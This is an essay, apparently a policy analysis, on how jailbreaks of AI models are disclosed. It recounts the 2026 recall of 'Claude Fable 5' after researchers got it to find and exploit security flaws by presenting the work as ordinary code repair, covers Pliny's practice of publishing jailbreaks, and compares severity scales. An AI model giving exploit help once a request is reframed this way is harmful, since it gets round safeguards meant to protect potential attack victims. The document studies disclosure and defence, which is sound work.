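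Private notice is useful only if the vendor can act on it. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, from the GPT-4o period, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for publishing immediately, doubted that vendors could. Pliny said that, to their knowledge, no vendor had fully patched any of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that a few retries or small changes of wording would restore one that seemed to have stopped working. A partial fix can still make an attack slower and less reliable, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

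The vendor also has to read the report, and several finders never got an answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal liability may be one reason. If a company keeps a record of a danger and somebody later gets hurt, the record could help that person prove negligence, so the company might prefer not to acknowledge the report.

Even if the vendor cooperates, the second premise supports delaying publication only until the vendor has made whatever improvements it intends to make. After that, delay no longer helps the vendor.

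The third premise mostly holds for a chatbot's ordinary customers, who lose little if a stranger jailbreaks the model, though an indirect prompt injection may harm them. But delay can harm other vendors with the same weakness, companies that have built products on the model, and governments, all of which could act on a warning.

Together, the premises justify withholding the exact text of a dangerous jailbreak, and sometimes its technique, but not permanent silence about its existence. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly follows this compromise. Its author discovered a universal jailbreak in August 2025 and that September began telling vendors that had a reporting channel. The post describes the jailbreak at a very high level, without the prompt, and explains the author's worry that even this description might help somebody reconstruct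 it.

### The argument for publishing

Supporters of publication hope to put pressure on vendors, warn product owners and let others improve their defences. These aims require different amounts of detail.

Pressure seems to change vendors' behaviour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks is much more open than its biological and chemical programme. The cyber channel followed a confrontation with the US government over Fable 5.

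A finder can put pressure on a vendor without publishing the prompt, but the vendor may then deny the claim, and the public would have no way to judge it. A trusted third party, such as CERT/CC or a government testing institute, could reproduce the jailbreak privately and confirm that it works. This would create most of the pressure that publishing the prompt would, with much less risk.

Product owners need a warning, but usually not the jailbreak itself. If a shoe shop knows that visitors can get dangerous answers from the model behind its chatbot, it can restrict the chatbot to questions about shoes, add its own filter or change vendors. To choose between these options, it needs to know which model is affected, what kind of output the jailbreak produces and how reliably it works. It could ask for the prompt privately if it wanted to test its new filter.

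The best argument for releasing technical detail is that it helps other vendors defend their models, since they can't test against an attack they have never seen. The UK AI Security Institute published a stronger method for finding jailbreaks in February 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says this began a period in which jailbreaks were easier to find, and notes that in April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Publication informed both defenders and attackers, and nobody has measured which side gained more.

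Private sharing is a possible alternative to publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement with members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it heavily and publish how much they do. The agreement wouldn't help academics or small vendors outside the Forum, so researchers still have reason to publish general findings about why defences fail.

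Someone who finds a serious jailbreak should publish that it exists and what it does after a short embargo, even if the vendor has only partly fixed it, but share the working text only with people who can use it for defense. There is little reason to withhold anything about a jailbreak that produces only rude or freely available material.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The most consequential jailbreak report so far caused a crisis before anyone had published it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

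In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Before the launch, government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and found weaknesses, but no universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

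Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 would identify security flaws if they presented the work as ordinary code repair. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that the finding reached the Trump administration through channels including a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. It was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, which would help show whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond before officials became involved.

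On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

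#### The administration's reasons and Anthropic's answer

The administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS says the administration acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

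This concern had some basis. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and a bypass discovered within days might have been the first of many. Officials could reverse a suspension but not a serious cyberattack. But nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, and the argument depended on whether the bypass gave access to anything unusual.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass.

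Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that if finding one could justify a recall, new releases by all the leading developers would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's first statement did not mention the code that demonstrated an exploit. The company disclosed it on 30 June and said that every model it had tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is correct, the Amazon report was evidence of an imperfect filter but not of a new danger to the public.

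#### The outside experts

Anthropic had privately asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the Amazon paper. She helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper.

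Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a guardrail. Turning the output into test scripts had still taken several manual steps, and programmers need a model that can repair code, explain the repair and write tests to confirm it. She thought nobody could meaningfully remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the opposite view and wrote that users had bypassed the restriction. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws when the researchers asked directly, then did similar work when they asked another way, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic says the refused task fell within its safety margin, which covers requests it blocks even though they are unlikely to do harm. Schneier can therefore be right that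 the safeguard failed even if, as Moussouris holds, the failure mattered little.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, according to Kahn. They argued that defenders needed the best tools, and that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, since GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar reviews. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so their letter doesn't independently confirm her reading of it, though it is good evidence about what other models could do.

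Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants closer scrutiny of AI, accepted that export restrictions might sometimes be justified. He told CyberScoop that they needed clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

Some evidence suggests that personal relations played a part. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", might have inflamed the dispute. Willison quotes a passage in which Axios reports hearing that a solution might come down to an "attitude fix". One anonymous source can't establish the government's motives, but neither remark concerns the severity of the jailbreak.

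#### The return of both models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a useful but incomplete fix. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice so many attempts.

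The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes these to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that she had predicted this, and that every American vendor now faced pressure to block too much to avoid similar treatment. She was right that blocking the technique would burden legitimate users, but her forecast that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong if she meant that nobody could block the technique.

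In this case, Amazon kept its method private, as advocates of withholding recommend, yet hundreds of millions of people still lost access to the model. Secrecy also made the dispute harder to settle, because almost nobody outside the companies and the government could check the evidence. A short public summary of what the model had produced, and which other models could produce it, would have made the recall much easier to judge and given attackers very little help.

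### Pliny's change of approach

Pliny had long favoured immediate publication. When OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak on X almost at once, claiming it produced output on drugs, firebombs, a nerve agent and malware. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the models, but Pliny went public instead of submitting the finding privately, Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported. Anyone could download GPT-OSS, so OpenAI could not repair copies already on other people's computers. Private notice was therefore less useful than it would have been for a hosted chatbot, although OpenAI could still have used it to improve later models.

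Pliny was equally quick with Fable 5, claiming to have "liberated" it shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, explosives and other subjects, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safeguards. The screenshots alone couldn't settle the dispute, because useful information about explosives can range from a textbook paragraph to a working recipe.

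Hall blames the shutdown on a single viral jailbreak, which sounds more like Pliny's post than Amazon's report. Anthropic and Kahn both trace the directive to Amazon, and their account is better supported. Pliny's post may still have made officials more worried.

In July 2026, Pliny announced that a claimed universal jailbreak would stay private for a disclosure period, citing fear of more model bans. Finders normally withhold a method to protect people from misuse, whereas Pliny wanted to avoid giving governments a reason to take models away. The two motives can lead to the same behaviour, but if a jailbreak is dangerous enough to justify a ban, someone whose main concern is keeping the model available would have a reason to hide it from the authorities as well as the public.

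The delay protects the public only if the vendor receives the jailbreak in the meantime and works on it. The announcement has some value as a warning, but outsiders can't check whether the jailbreak is universal without the prompt or an independent test. One person's decision is weak evidence of a wider change among jailbreakers, but it does show that the Fable 5 recall worried at least one finder who had not been persuaded by appeals for responsible disclosure or a prize fund of half a million dollars.

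### How severe is a jailbreak?

The Fable 5 dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the government and Anthropic had no shared way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Two proposals appeared within weeks. CNAS published one on 26 June, and Anthropic released a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale soon after Fable 5 returned. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

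| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how harmful the output is, and whether people could get it elsewhere |
| How widely does it apply? | Breadth: how many attack tasks it works on | Universality: one prompt, one subject or several subjects |
| How much work does it take? | Ease of weaponisation: the effort and skill with models that an attack needs | No separate criterion |
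| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth: a single exchange, a conversation or an agent's extended work |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's criteria cover any subject and don't use numerical scores. CNAS would have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, assess each jailbreak. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity. An assessor adds up points on four axes and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

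If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easily it works. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum that assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it if no near-term mitigation exists, for example. OpenAI cited the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from its 2023 bounty, while on this scale it makes them more urgent. The scale has the better priorities, although a bounty team and a safety team may reasonably ask different questions.

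#### Scoring an invented finding

Suppose the hobbyist discovers a jailbreak that gets a coding model to write working attacks on a common type of flaw in online shops. Other public models can produce similar attacks after some effort, but her jailbreak works on the first or second try.

| Axis | If she reports it privately | If she posts the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low but above zero, since it saves novices time and gives experts little | The same |
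| Breadth | Fairly low, since it covers many shops but only one type of flaw | The same |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, since it takes little skill or effort | The same |
| Discoverability | Zero, if the vendor trusts her to keep it confidential | Full marks |

The private report would probably score low or perhaps medium, and posting the prompt could raise the score. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because more people can use a public jailbreak. But if the vendor also uses the score to decide which report to handle first, a finder who reports privately might wait longer for a repair than one who goes straight to social media. A vendor could avoid this by ranking repairs as if every reported jailbreak were already public, and using the ordinary score only for emergencies.

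Capability gain also depends on the date because, as SecurityBrief UK puts it, the baseline shifts when scanners and other models catch up. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can find Log4Shell.

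This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it could hide a collective problem. If five vendors release models that can all do the same dangerous thing once jailbroken, each vendor can point to the other four and call its own jailbreak unimportant. Assessors should therefore compare a jailbroken model with other models under their normal safeguards, not with other jailbroken models. They should also track how dangerous the baseline has become.

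According to Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding gave an attacker nothing new, so it would presumably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a damaging dispute over that finding, and had an obvious interest in a method that would rate it as minor. The criteria are still reasonable, and CNAS arrived at fairly similar ones. A greater problem is that a vendor can apply them generously to itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the vendor overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

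### Does the threat of a recall make people more open?

Anthropic became more open after the recall. Losing its newest product for 19 days gave it a strong reason to show that it takes reports seriously. It started the public channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, shared its draft scale and promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.

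The same threat gives vendors reasons to be secretive. If acknowledging a report could lead to a recall, a company may prefer to dispute it, leave it unanswered or put the finder under a non-disclosure agreement. If Axios's source was right about Moussouris, vendors may also hesitate to show a contested report to an outside expert, even though such disputes most need independent review. These effects are harder to observe than a new reporting form, so Anthropic's visible improvements probably give too favourable a picture of the threat's effects.

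Finders face mixed incentives too. A finder whose vendor won't answer now knows that a government can get the vendor's attention. But a hobbyist who likes a model, or whose work depends on it, may keep quiet for fear of losing it, and a competitor may exaggerate a narrow flaw in the hope of getting the model recalled. Amazon's finding reached the White House with the help of its chief executive, while a hobbyist with a more serious jailbreak might get only an automated reply.

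Much of this follows from how unpredictable the government's response was. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, try variants and test them on other companies' models. The government would then respond in proportion to the risk, by asking for a patch, restricting access to verified users or shutting off public access. Testing on other models would have directly addressed the central question about Fable 5, and could probably have been done quickly, given Anthropic's list of models that could do the same work.

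CNAS's plan would use the same process to authorise public disclosure. Disclosure needs a time limit, because officials who have just ordered or refused a recall also have a reputation to protect. If officials had to publish a short summary of each serious case within, say, 60 days, with the severity score and the vendor's response but no working prompt, finders could report a jailbreak without hiding it indefinitely or giving it to everyone.
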